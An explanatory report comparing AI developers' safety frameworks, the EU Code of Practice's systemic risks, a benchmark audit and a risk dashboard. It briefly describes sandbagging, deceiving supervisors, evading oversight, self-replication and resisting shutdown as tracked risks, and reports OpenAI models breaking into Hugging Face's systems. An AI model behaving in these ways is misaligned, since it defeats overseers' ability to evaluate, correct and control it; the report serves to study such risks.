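Grids and demand scales describe what a task requires, whatever its purpose. AI developers also keep much shorter lists of abilities, chosen because they could help cause a catastrophe. These abilities are the threat categories in a developer's *safety framework*, which sets a threshold for each and specifies the precautions the company will take if a model crosses it.

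### From a severe harm to a threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts with severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI then develops a *threat model*, an account of who could cause such harm and how. Finally, it sets a *capability threshold*, a description of what a model could do at the point where its help would make the harm much more likely.

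One such harm is a biological attack by a non-state group. OpenAI's tests cover five stages of such an attack, from idea to release. A model reaches the lower of OpenAI's two thresholds if it can meaningfully help a "novice", someone with only basic relevant training, create a known biological threat. The help must be *counterfactual*, meaning it goes beyond what the novice could have got from the tools available in 2021.

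How much danger AI adds depends heavily on which step of a plan it helps with. Suppose a plan has five independent steps, and the people behind it have a 90% chance of completing each of four steps but only a 5% chance of completing the fifth. The plan then succeeds with a probability of 0.9⁴ × 0.05, or 3.3%. If AI makes the four easy steps certain, this rises only to 5%. If AI instead raises the chance of completing the hard step to 50%, the plan's chance of success rises to 33%. A model could therefore do very well on a test of the easy steps while adding little danger.

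OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the framework covers and decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. Its internal Safety Advisory Group can also ask for slower investigations, such as laboratory studies. The testers use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses requests, because an attacker might get around the refusals. OpenAI still treats the results as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, since someone may later find a way to get better performance from the same model.

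### OpenAI's categories in 2023 and 2025

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. In August 2026, OpenAI described the framework's aim as identifying progress in capabilities and then planning what the company would do. The April 2025 version rearranged three of the four original categories.

| 2023 category | Place in the 2025 version |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Tracked |
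| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Chemical and biological tracked; radiological and nuclear moved to research |
| Model autonomy | AI self-improvement tracked; two other parts moved to research |
| Persuasion | Removed |

OpenAI tests for its *Tracked Categories* whenever it releases a model the framework covers, and prepares safeguards for them. Each tracked category has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI is still working on threat models and tests for its *Research Categories*.

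| Tracked category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Helps a novice create a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably protected targets, or the discovery and use of important security flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without people, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
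| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as a mid-career research engineer assigned to every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates AI research |

OpenAI gives two signs that a model has reached the Critical level for self-improvement. The first is a research agent better than any human scientist. The second is developing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is four weeks, which implies 20 weeks in 2024. OpenAI calls the second sign a lagging indicator, because it would confirm the acceleration only after it had lasted for months.

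The 2025 version also allows OpenAI to release a model at the High level if its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model with more than a "medium risk" (Fortune, 2025).

### Five criteria for tracking a category

OpenAI tracks a category only if the risk meets all five of these criteria, which it based partly on a framework from Meta:

- *Plausible:* there is an identifiable way for advanced AI to cause the severe harm.
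- *Measurable:* tests can closely follow the potential for that harm.
- *Severe:* the harm fits OpenAI's definition.
- *Net new:* the same people couldn't already cause it at that scale or cost with existing tools, such as those of 2021.
- *Instantaneous or irremediable:* people feel the harm immediately, or it becomes inevitable because nobody has a feasible remedy.

The last criterion may exclude some severe harms. Suppose AI makes it cheap to defraud millions of people, and the losses reach $300 billion over five years. The harm is plausible and severe, the low cost makes it net new, and researchers could test how well a model deceives people. But the losses build up slowly, and banks and police can respond along the way, so the category would probably fail this last criterion.

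OpenAI's measurability criterion limits its tracked categories to what it can test, so coverage of those categories should always be 100%, as it is for a list built from benchmarks. The 2025 version of its framework also names five research categories. If none of these counted as tested, coverage of the combined list would be three of eight, or 38%.

Two of the five come from the old autonomy category. *Long-range autonomy* is a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. *Autonomous replication and adaptation* is its ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources. OpenAI separated them from self-improvement because they need different tests and their threat models were less mature.

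*Sandbagging* means performing differently in a test than in real use, and *undermining safeguards* includes deceiving the people or systems that supervise the model. OpenAI defines both as an "ability and propensity", so its list mixes capabilities with propensities. Including propensities is useful in practice because if a model hides its abilities during tests, the results for every other category become unreliable.

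The fifth research category is nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI moved it there because much of the necessary knowledge is classified and can't be fully studied outside government, and because building a nuclear weapon also takes rare materials and equipment. The physical barriers are a good reason to worry less about AI's contribution, but secrecy only makes that contribution harder to measure.

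### Why OpenAI removed persuasion

OpenAI gives several reasons for removing persuasion. It already prohibits using its products to manipulate political views, and it investigates influence operations, which are organized attempts to sway public opinion. It thinks many of the problems need solutions across society, such as labels that show where content came from. It also says the risks from persuasion don't fit its criteria, in particular its definition of severe harm.

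These reasons differ in strength. A ban on political manipulation doesn't make measuring persuasion less useful, since OpenAI also has safeguards against biological weapons and still tracks that risk. A need for action across society doesn't either, since lawmakers would want to know how persuasive models have become. The severity argument is stronger, because it is hard to trace thousands of deaths to a model's ability to change minds when many people and institutions contribute to what happens afterward. But this also means that a slow, widely spread harm is unlikely to meet the criteria, however large it becomes.

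According to Fortune, some experts praised the revision for its clearer categories and its attention to replication and the evasion of safeguards, while others were concerned. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi objected that OpenAI was downgrading or excluding key risks, though he added that other companies were doing some of the things he criticized.

Part of the ability remains on OpenAI's list under long-range autonomy, whose definition includes *social engineering* (deceiving people to get access or information) where an attack requires it. A model could therefore count as more autonomous if it became better at deceiving an employee on the phone, but not if it became better at changing votes.

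Harmful manipulation also has its own heading in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, next to loss of control. When OpenAI (2026) announced the framework in May 2026, it said the document explains how its practices align with legal requirements, including a California law and the EU's code of practice. Manipulation is presumably included because it is one of the EU code's four risks. OpenAI therefore has two lists for the same models, and only one includes manipulation.

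### The rewrite announced in August 2026

In 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level. On August 7, 2026, it said it could not rule out that Astra, then an unreleased model, had critical cyber capabilities. By August 18 it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed the model at Critical under the existing version.

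OpenAI doesn't seem to have published the rewrite as of early December 2026. The posts on its *Safety* news page from October 7 to November 9 don't include a new version, and OpenAI was still using the old levels on November 5, when it rated another model, GPT-6 Cyber, as Critical. It is too early to say whether the rewrite will bring back persuasion or start tracking autonomy.

OpenAI has changed its practices in the meantime. It announced the rewrite after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* calls for an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed making structured, evidence-based arguments about risk before training continues, and said the company was working on a framework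 for them. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) favored training the company's most advanced models without live internet access and described monitoring in most of the settings where the company uses them.

These measures depend less on threat categories. A company that cuts a model off from the internet during training doesn't need to know whether the model would otherwise attack a website, copy itself or do something nobody has listed.

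### How three developers' lists differ

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework contain similar lists of threat categories. The table uses version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework. Both companies revise their lists, so later versions may differ.

| Ability | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, February 2026 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
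|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | One tracked category with two levels | Separate thresholds for non-novel and novel weapons | One category, together with nuclear and radiological weapons |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research category | No separate threshold | Part of the category above |
| Cyberattack | Tracked category | No separate threshold | Misuse category |
| Manipulation | Removed | No separate threshold | Misuse category |
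| AI research | Tracked as AI self-improvement | Part of automated research in key fields | Separate thresholds for accelerating and automating AI research |
| Acting against human control | Research categories | High-stakes sabotage | Reasoning that could undermine human control, with an exploratory approach |

Only chemical and biological weapons and AI research have thresholds in all three lists. A company may still run tests in a domain without a threshold, but its framework doesn't specify a response to the results.

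Developers' frameworks differ most on manipulation. Google DeepMind added it to its framework five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own. Google DeepMind's threshold covers models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations and cause severe harm as a result. If both companies measured the same improvement in a model's ability to manipulate people, only Google DeepMind would have a threshold to compare it with.

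All three lists include AI research, but they define the category differently. OpenAI measures it by how fast AI progresses and how much models help its own researchers. Anthropic also includes other fields in which very fast research could threaten international security. A model that automated weapons research but was no better at improving AI could cross Anthropic's threshold without counting as self-improvement under OpenAI's framework.

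For autonomy, the lists differ in the kind of thing they describe. OpenAI's research categories cover capabilities and, in part, propensities. Anthropic's sabotage threshold also depends on how much people rely on a model and what it has access to. A model could move closer to this threshold without becoming more capable, just because a company gave it more passwords. Including these factors makes sense for managing risk, but it makes the threshold a poor measure of progress in capabilities.

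### Known and novel weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The threshold for non-novel weapons covers models that could help people with basic technical training, and the threshold for novel weapons covers models that could help experts create something worse than past catastrophes. A single biology score could hide which group a model helps.

OpenAI makes a similar distinction between known and novel threats but uses it to separate its High threshold from its Critical one, which implies that a model reaches High first. Suppose a model can give experts original ideas but can't guide a beginner through basic laboratory work. If known and novel weapons had separate thresholds, the model could cross only the one for novel weapons. On OpenAI's scale, it could be rated Critical, and readers would assume that it had also met the test for High.

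OpenAI's Critical level also combines two abilities. A model can reach it by helping an expert develop a new threat or by completing the work without people, even if the threat is already known. The label alone doesn't show which ability the model has, although a company or government might respond differently to each.

OpenAI puts chemistry and biology in one category. It prioritizes biological tests and uses them as indicators for the whole category because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. This saves effort, but the tests might miss a model's improvement if it occurred only in chemistry, a gap that separate categories would make visible.

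### Irregular's parts of a cyberattack

Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, divides cyber capability much more finely. Its *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis* lists five main capabilities with 12 parts.

| Capability | Parts |
|---|---|
| Gathering intelligence | From public sources; from inside a network |
| Developing tools | Creating specialized software |
| Using tools | Specialized tools; tools already on a system |
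| Staying hidden | Avoiding detection; adapting to a target; hiding traces afterward |
| Gaining access | Finding new flaws; exploiting flaws; recognizing known flaws; deceiving people |

A company that tests only whether a model can find and exploit new flaws covers OpenAI's one cyber category, but only one of Irregular's five capabilities and two of their 12 parts. Irregular listed 11 parts until April 2025, when version 1.1 added the recognition of known flaws. Irregular warns that the parts are examples, so covering all 12 wouldn't mean that a company had tested everything.

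Irregular separates these capabilities from *domains*, the settings in which someone uses them. Its four examples are industrial systems, mobile devices, long operations inside a network, and supply chains, where an attacker tampers with something the target uses. Gathering intelligence before an attack differs greatly from gathering it inside a network. Combining the 12 parts with the four settings gives 48 cells, but the settings overlap, so the same activity can fall into more than one cell.

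Irregular also lists *strengths*, which are rare advantages such as the ability to break common encryption. It regards these as game-changers because they allow many more attacks, or attacks on otherwise safe targets. If every entry counted equally, gaining one such strength would hardly change a model's total score, even though the model might have become far more dangerous.

The list leaves out general programming, planning and the coordination of many steps. Irregular argues that including such general skills would leave the list without a clear limit, since cyber work also requires English. It also says that its tests already involve some of these skills and that others test programming enough. The list does include developing specialized tools, despite the overlap with programming, because Irregular has found this skill distinct enough to test separately.

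This keeps the list focused, but the list can't replace OpenAI's threshold. One way a model can reach Critical is by planning and carrying out an attack when given only a general goal, and Irregular says that weaknesses in planning commonly hold AI systems back. A model that improved only at planning might do no better on any of the 12 parts when tested separately, yet become able to complete a whole attack. A monitor therefore needs to test complete attacks as well as the parts. Elliott gave the OECD the same advice about testing human abilities, recommending tests of both whole tasks and their parts.

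### The link from measurement to decisions

The main advantage of threat categories is that a result leads to action, and the action depends on the category. When a model reaches High in cybersecurity, OpenAI requires stronger security, protection against misuse before release, and protection against the model's own misbehavior before large-scale internal use. For High in self-improvement, it requires only stronger security. By contrast, nobody has to do anything when a model's score on the Artificial Analysis index rises.

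When OpenAI found that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for Astra, it slowed the model's development and paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Acting before it was certain was sensible, since tests give only a lower bound on a model's capabilities. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers at release.

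Measured abilities don't fully determine OpenAI's precautions. Its Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the company's leaders can reject them, with oversight from a board committee. OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, so the same measured ability could lead to different precautions depending on what competitors do. To lower them, OpenAI would have to announce the change, stay more protective than that developer and judge that the overall risk wouldn't rise meaningfully.

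The 2025 framework also didn't specify which safeguards would be enough at Critical, as ailabwatch pointed out at the time in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. The framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had worked them out. Critical is also the highest level, so there is no threshold for progress beyond it. Astra and GPT-6 Cyber have the same rating, so their ratings don't show whether one is much more capable than the other.

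### Harms nobody has modeled or can measure

A list of threat models can include only harms that somebody has thought of. OpenAI's first criterion requires an identifiable path to the harm, so an ability with unknown dangers can't qualify. The measurability criterion also excludes some known dangers. OpenAI made nuclear weapons a research category rather than a tracked one partly because of secrecy, and it left autonomy off the tracked list because the threat models were immature.

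OpenAI replies that research categories let it prepare for risks it does not yet track. It reviews these categories periodically and can turn them into tracked ones, and it says its other safety work covers many harms too small for the framework. It also argues that a high bar lets it give the worst risks the attention they deserve. This argument has some merit, because a company that had to set thresholds for fifty vague dangers might test for all of them badly.

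OpenAI's research categories have weaker consequences than its tracked categories. Its planned response to long-range autonomy applies only if the model is also High or Critical in a tracked category, so a very autonomous model that was below High in all three would not trigger it. OpenAI's reasoning is presumably that autonomy does severe harm only when combined with a dangerous skill, but this assumes that the tracked categories cover every skill that matters.

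A general measure of capability might catch what the list misses. On December 1, 2026, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported that OpenAI's leaders had proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. They would base the limits on *perplexity*, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

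Here p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of 10% has a perplexity of 10. Better models have lower perplexity.

Such a limit could apply before anyone had worked out what a new model might be dangerous for. To go beyond the first limit, developers would mainly have to show that they can still monitor their models. But perplexity doesn't show which harm has become more likely, so a company couldn't use it to choose between protections against hackers and against biological weapons. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Since OpenAI calculated its published figures on its own internal code, outsiders can't check them.

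## The EU's risk categories and an audit of 194,955 benchmark questions

Developers write their own threat categories, but several of the largest have also agreed to assess risks listed by the European Union. The EU's AI Act regulates *general-purpose AI models*, which can do many kinds of tasks, and sets stricter rules for models that pose a *systemic risk*. Companies can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) announced the final version on July 10, 2025, and credits it to 13 independent experts, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders.

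*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that have signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the risk categories. Meta isn't on the list.

That chapter applies only to the most advanced models. The AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The experts who led the chapter's drafting say they had only 5 to 15 companies in mind, and they warn that hundreds of models may pass the threshold within a few years. Their statement accompanies *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text.

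### Four risks that every signatory assesses

The official text, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), specifies four systemic risks.

| Risk | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Enabling attacks or accidents, for example by making weapons much easier to obtain or more damaging |
| Loss of control | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
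| Cyber offence | Enabling large, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical systems |
| Harmful manipulation | Strategically distorting the behavior or beliefs of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers |

The categories overlap. Deception, for example, appears under both loss of control and harmful manipulation. Automated AI research has its own threshold in all three developers' frameworks but falls under loss of control here.

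Companies must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Examples include discrimination, loss of privacy, environmental damage and concentration of power. Each company decides which of these risks its model poses.

The four specified risks have stricter rules. For each one, a company must define measurable capability levels, including at least one its model hasn't reached. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework alone would not meet this requirement for Astra, which has already reached the framework's highest cyber level. For any other risk, a company may use different criteria if capability levels are unsuitable.

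In March 2025, CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objected that the draft's selected risks left out discrimination and privacy, although the AI Act mentions both. The final four specified risks also leave them out, but both remain among the examples that companies consider, and discriminatory bias is on the Code's list of propensities.

### The lists of capabilities and propensities

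The Code also lists 37 possible *sources* of systemic risk: 14 capabilities, 10 propensities and 13 other factors. The other factors include how many people use a model, which tools it has access to and how easily someone could steal it. All three lists are open to additions.

A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organization FAR.AI, called the lists "pretty state-of-the-art". They are broad, but their entries are very different in kind. One list includes both the ability to process images and sound, which is harmless by itself, and the ability to help build a nuclear weapon.

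*Bench-2-CoP* (August 2025), by Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, audits benchmark questions against these lists. The team reviewed public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google and compiled a table of 23 commonly used benchmarks. They kept five of these and added Humanity's Last Exam.

| Benchmark | Questions | Content |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 115,700 | Academic and professional subjects |
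| BBQ | 58,492 | Social stereotypes |
| CommonsenseQA | 10,962 | Common sense |
| Big Bench Hard | 6,511 | Varied tasks that earlier models found hard |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | Very hard questions written by experts |
| TruthfulQA | 790 | Questions that tempt models into common falsehoods |
| **Total** | **194,955** | |

MMLU and BBQ account for 89% of the questions. MMLU has fewer than 16,000 questions according to the paper that introduced it, so the audit's count probably includes a large set of training questions distributed with the test.

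Prandi and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to label every question, allowing more than one label per question. They chose it after comparing three models' labels with those experts had given to a sample of 597 questions. Gemini agreed with the experts most closely, with a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.

The sample provides little evidence of how well Gemini recognizes the rare categories. At the rates in Gemini's later labels, it would have contained about 47 capability labels, about 34 of them for processing several kinds of input. It probably contained no questions on cyberattacks or weapons, so Gemini's ability to recognize those is unknown.

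The next two tables match the Code's wording to the audit's counts.

| Capability in the Code | Questions |
|---|---|
| Offensive cyber | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and similar weapons | 17 |
| Causing persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights | Not in the audit |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | 642 |
| Operating autonomously | 5 |
| Adaptively learning new tasks | 169 |
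| Long-horizon planning, forecasting or strategizing | 851 |
| Reasoning about itself | 11 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replicating, self-improving or modifying its own environment | 0 |
| Automating AI research and development | 0 |
| Processing several kinds of input | 9,502 |
| Using tools, including computers | 191 |
| Controlling physical systems | 277 |

| Propensity in the Code | Questions |
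|---|---|
| Misalignment with human intent; misalignment with human values | 813 (one category in the audit) |
| Using capabilities in harmful ways | 1,857 |
| Hallucinating, producing misinformation or obscuring sources | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Lack of reliable performance | 36,258 |
| Lawlessness | 1,353 |
| Harmful resistance to changed goals, or seeking power | 15 |
| Colluding with other AI systems | 0 |
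| Failing to coordinate, or conflict, with other AI systems | 0 |

The audit has 13 capabilities and 9 propensities because it omits one capability from the EU's list and merges two propensities. It also leaves out the 13 other factors, many of which no question could test. The counts are approximate because the audit's tables differ slightly. For example, one gives 106,680 questions for hallucination.

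Some of the audit's paraphrases change the Code's meaning. The audit describes lawlessness as suggesting or facilitating illegal activities, while the Code uses the term for a model that itself acts without reasonable regard to legal duties or to people's legally protected interests. For reasoning about itself, one of the Code's examples is a model's ability to know that it is being evaluated. The audit's 11 questions, all from TruthfulQA, test whether a model can recognize the limits of its knowledge, so a model could do well on them without being able to tell that it is being evaluated.

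Some labels are doubtful too. Gemini labeled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as testing a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways, the same number it labeled as testing hallucination. The exam tests academic knowledge, so a labeling error seems more likely than Prandi and colleagues' explanation, which is that the exam anticipates future risks.

### How harmful manipulation reached 88%

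The Code doesn't say which capabilities and propensities belong to which of the four risks, so Prandi and colleagues asked their own experts to match them. They then added up the labels for each risk and divided by 194,955. For harmful manipulation, the sum is

104,640 (hallucination) + 56,249 (bias) + 9,502 (several kinds of input) + 813 (misalignment) + 642 (manipulation) = 171,846

That is 88.1% of 194,955, which the paper gives as 88.2%. The paper concludes that the industry is well equipped to measure risks related to misinformation and stereotyping. But only 642 questions, or 0.33%, are labelled for manipulating, persuading or deceiving. A reader who saw only the 88% could easily think benchmarks test manipulation thoroughly.

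Most of the other questions have little to do with manipulation. MMLU supplies 88,648 of the hallucination labels, because the audit treats a wrong answer to a factual question, such as the date of a treaty, as a hallucination. Most of the questions labelled as involving several kinds of input only describe something visual, like a geometric figure, in words. The misalignment questions mostly test knowledge of ethical theories.

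The sum also counts some questions more than once. BBQ has 58,492 questions, but the audit's detailed tables give it 59,818 labels from these five categories:

54,202 + 4,018 + 1,527 + 68 + 3 = 59,818

At least 1,326 of these labels must therefore be second or third labels on questions that already had one. Across all six benchmarks, the propensity labels alone outnumber the questions.

The labels for other things inflate the figure more than double counting does. Removing duplicates could lower it no further than 156,864 questions, or 80% of the total, and only if the most common of the five labels in each benchmark already included every question with any of the other four. Removing the labels for other things lowers it to 0.33%.

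Cyber offence has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its total of 1,595 consists of 1,353 labels for lawlessness, 191 for using tools, 31 for offensive cyber, 15 for seeking power and 5 for autonomy. The 31 questions labelled as offensive cyber are 0.016% of all questions.

| Risk | Sum of labels | Share of questions | Most direct label | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.1% | 642 | 0.33% |
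| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 | 0.009% |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 | 0.016% |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | None | None |

Benchmarks test weapons about twice as much as cyberattacks according to the sums, but they test cyberattacks more according to the direct labels. Of the 844 questions counted under loss of control, 813 are misalignment questions that also count toward manipulation.

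A harm usually depends on several abilities and tendencies, so it is reasonable to add up the questions about them. An AI that helps a hacker, for example, needs to use tools as well as find security flaws. But if an attack needs both, a thousand questions about one can't make up for having none about the other. Reporting the count for each ability and tendency separately would show the gap.

A risk's share of the questions is also a poor measure of its coverage. Adding 200,000 mathematics questions to the collection would cut every risk's share by about half, even though the tests for those risks would stay the same.

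### What the zeros do not show

The audit's most striking result is that three capabilities and two propensities had no questions at all. Labeling errors probably don't explain this. In the sample, Gemini found 76% of the capability labels that the experts had assigned. If the benchmarks contained three questions on evading oversight and Gemini had a 76% chance of finding each one, it would miss all three only about 1% of the time. That rate may not hold for such unusual questions, but the zeros are plausible given the benchmarks' subjects.

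The audit's results are much weaker evidence about AI testing in general. Prandi and colleagues excluded coding and mathematics benchmarks because they considered them less relevant to safety, but coding is an important part of both cyberattacks and AI research. The excluded benchmarks include SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software and which both OpenAI and Anthropic used. The audit also omits SecureBio, a biosecurity benchmark that the same two companies used. It can't have been left out for lack of relevance to safety, and including it would probably have raised the count of 17 for weapons.

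None of the six benchmarks tests agents. Researchers can let two AI systems interact and observe whether they collude, and a multiple-choice question to a single model is a poor substitute. Such questions are also a poor substitute for observing whether a model copies itself or escapes supervision, which it would have to do over many steps.

The audit also leaves out developers' internal tests for dangerous capabilities, such as those OpenAI uses for its tracked categories. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies also have outside organizations such as METR and Apollo test their models, often confidentially, but reply that these tests aren't part of a standard public record. This is a fair criticism because outsiders can't check confidential results, but it doesn't show that the tests haven't been done.

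The Code requires open-ended testing, so companies can't rely on question sets alone. Its examples of suitable methods include simulations, attempts to make a model misbehave, and studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task. The audit supports the conclusion that popular public benchmarks are not enough to assess the four risks, but it doesn't show that companies have left those risks untested.

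### A dashboard for the same four risks

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, September 2026) started with safety benchmarks instead of popular ones. It grouped 1,188 questions and tasks from 19 public benchmarks under the Code's four risks by linking each benchmark to a specific harm and each harm to a risk, and it tested 18 models. All four risks therefore have tests, which shows how much the audit's low counts depended on its choice of benchmarks.

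The dashboard has no separate categories for the Code's 14 capabilities, so it can report a score for loss of control without showing whether any test involves automated AI research or self-replication, two of the capabilities for which the audit found no questions.

Each model is tested on an item in several forms. The original form doesn't count toward the score, because it may have been in the model's training data. The next four forms change the wording, level of formality or framing, or ask the model to reconsider its answer. The last puts the request into a realistic workplace scenario with invented documents and some pressure to comply. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is safer.

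Users can switch between two ways of combining the results. The *average* gives the workplace scenario half the weight and the four other variations together the other half. The *worst case* takes the model's lowest score on each item and then averages these over all items. These four models show how much the choice matters:

| Model | Average | Worst case | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.92 | 73.22 | 16.70 |
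| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.42 | 35.83 | 36.59 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.35 | 50.28 | 22.07 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 64.29 | 33.83 | 30.46 |

Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B are practically tied on average, but in the worst case Llama is more than 14 points behind Gemma and close to DeepSeek V4 Flash. Llama's safe behavior apparently depends much more than Gemma's on how someone phrases a request. For a weapons risk, the worst case is probably more informative, because an attacker can keep rewording a request until one version works. The average is a better guide to what happens when people ask once.

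Even slight inconsistency can put a model's worst-case score far below its average. Suppose a model responds safely 90% of the time, independently for each of the five scored forms of an item. Its average score is 90, but its worst-case score is only 59, because it responds safely to all five forms 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time. The drops of about 15 to 37 points across the 18 models are therefore not all evidence of a special weakness. Adding more forms would lower the worst-case scores further even if the models stayed the same.

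The result also depends on whether each rewritten item still tests the same harm as the original. A human reviewer checked 96 rewritten items and found that 83% did. For harmful manipulation, only 67% of 24 items did, so the worst-case scores for that risk are the least reliable.

A slider lets users include how capable a model is:

score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

Here s is the safety score, c is the model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and w is the weight the user chooses. The combined score measures propensity at w = 0, where only the model's behavior counts, and lack of capability at w = 1. Suppose a strong model has s = 80 and c = 50, and a weak one has s = 60 and c = 10. The strong model scores higher at w = 0, by 80 to 60. At w = 0.5, the weak one scores higher, by 73 to 63, because it could do less harm if it misbehaved.

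Capability matters for risk, but a general index is a crude way to include it because it gives a model the same value of c for cyberattacks and for biological weapons. A new version of the index can also change the risk score even if the model stays the same. When Claude Fable 5's index score fell from 60 to 50 between versions, a dashboard with w = 0.5 and s = 80 would have raised its safety score from 57 to 63.

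The overall grade weights the four risks equally. OpenAI's overall score of 67.5, for example, includes 82.4 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and 55.4 for harmful manipulation. Users can open each risk to see which benchmarks contributed.

Emmerson and colleagues don't present the scores as proof of safety or legal compliance, but it may be hard to convey that limit to users. They asked 21 people to explore the dashboard and rate their own understanding. Twenty said they understood whether a higher score was better, but only ten said they understood what the score does not represent.

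## Recent advances placed in each scheme

Six advances reported between September 2025 and November 2026 show how the schemes differ in practice. AI systems worked alone on longer software tasks, solved open mathematical problems, took on more AI research, persuaded people better than experts did, coordinated in large groups, and recognized when someone was testing them.

### The evidence for the six advances

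METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures autonomous software work by *time horizon*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length, measured by how long human experts take, at which METR expects an AI agent to succeed half the time. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. METR, quoted in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, said this was near the limit of what it could measure without new tasks.

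Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

For mathematics, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a test of 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) explain that Bloom picked them from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. Each model gets one attempt per problem and can spend up to $300 on it. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, while four other models solved none. In further attempts, mostly with larger budgets, Astra brought its total to five. By October 29, people and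 AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), and many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs.

Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude was leading parts of its AI research. METR examined the company's research from August 12 to October 29 and published its findings on November 5. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR very tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI use, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). But Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mainly use AI as an assistant, so there is stronger evidence that AI speeds up research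 than that it leads it.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on persuasion, with 18,978 conversations. In three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. AI shifted their views by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. In the fourth, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and canvassers by 7 pence.

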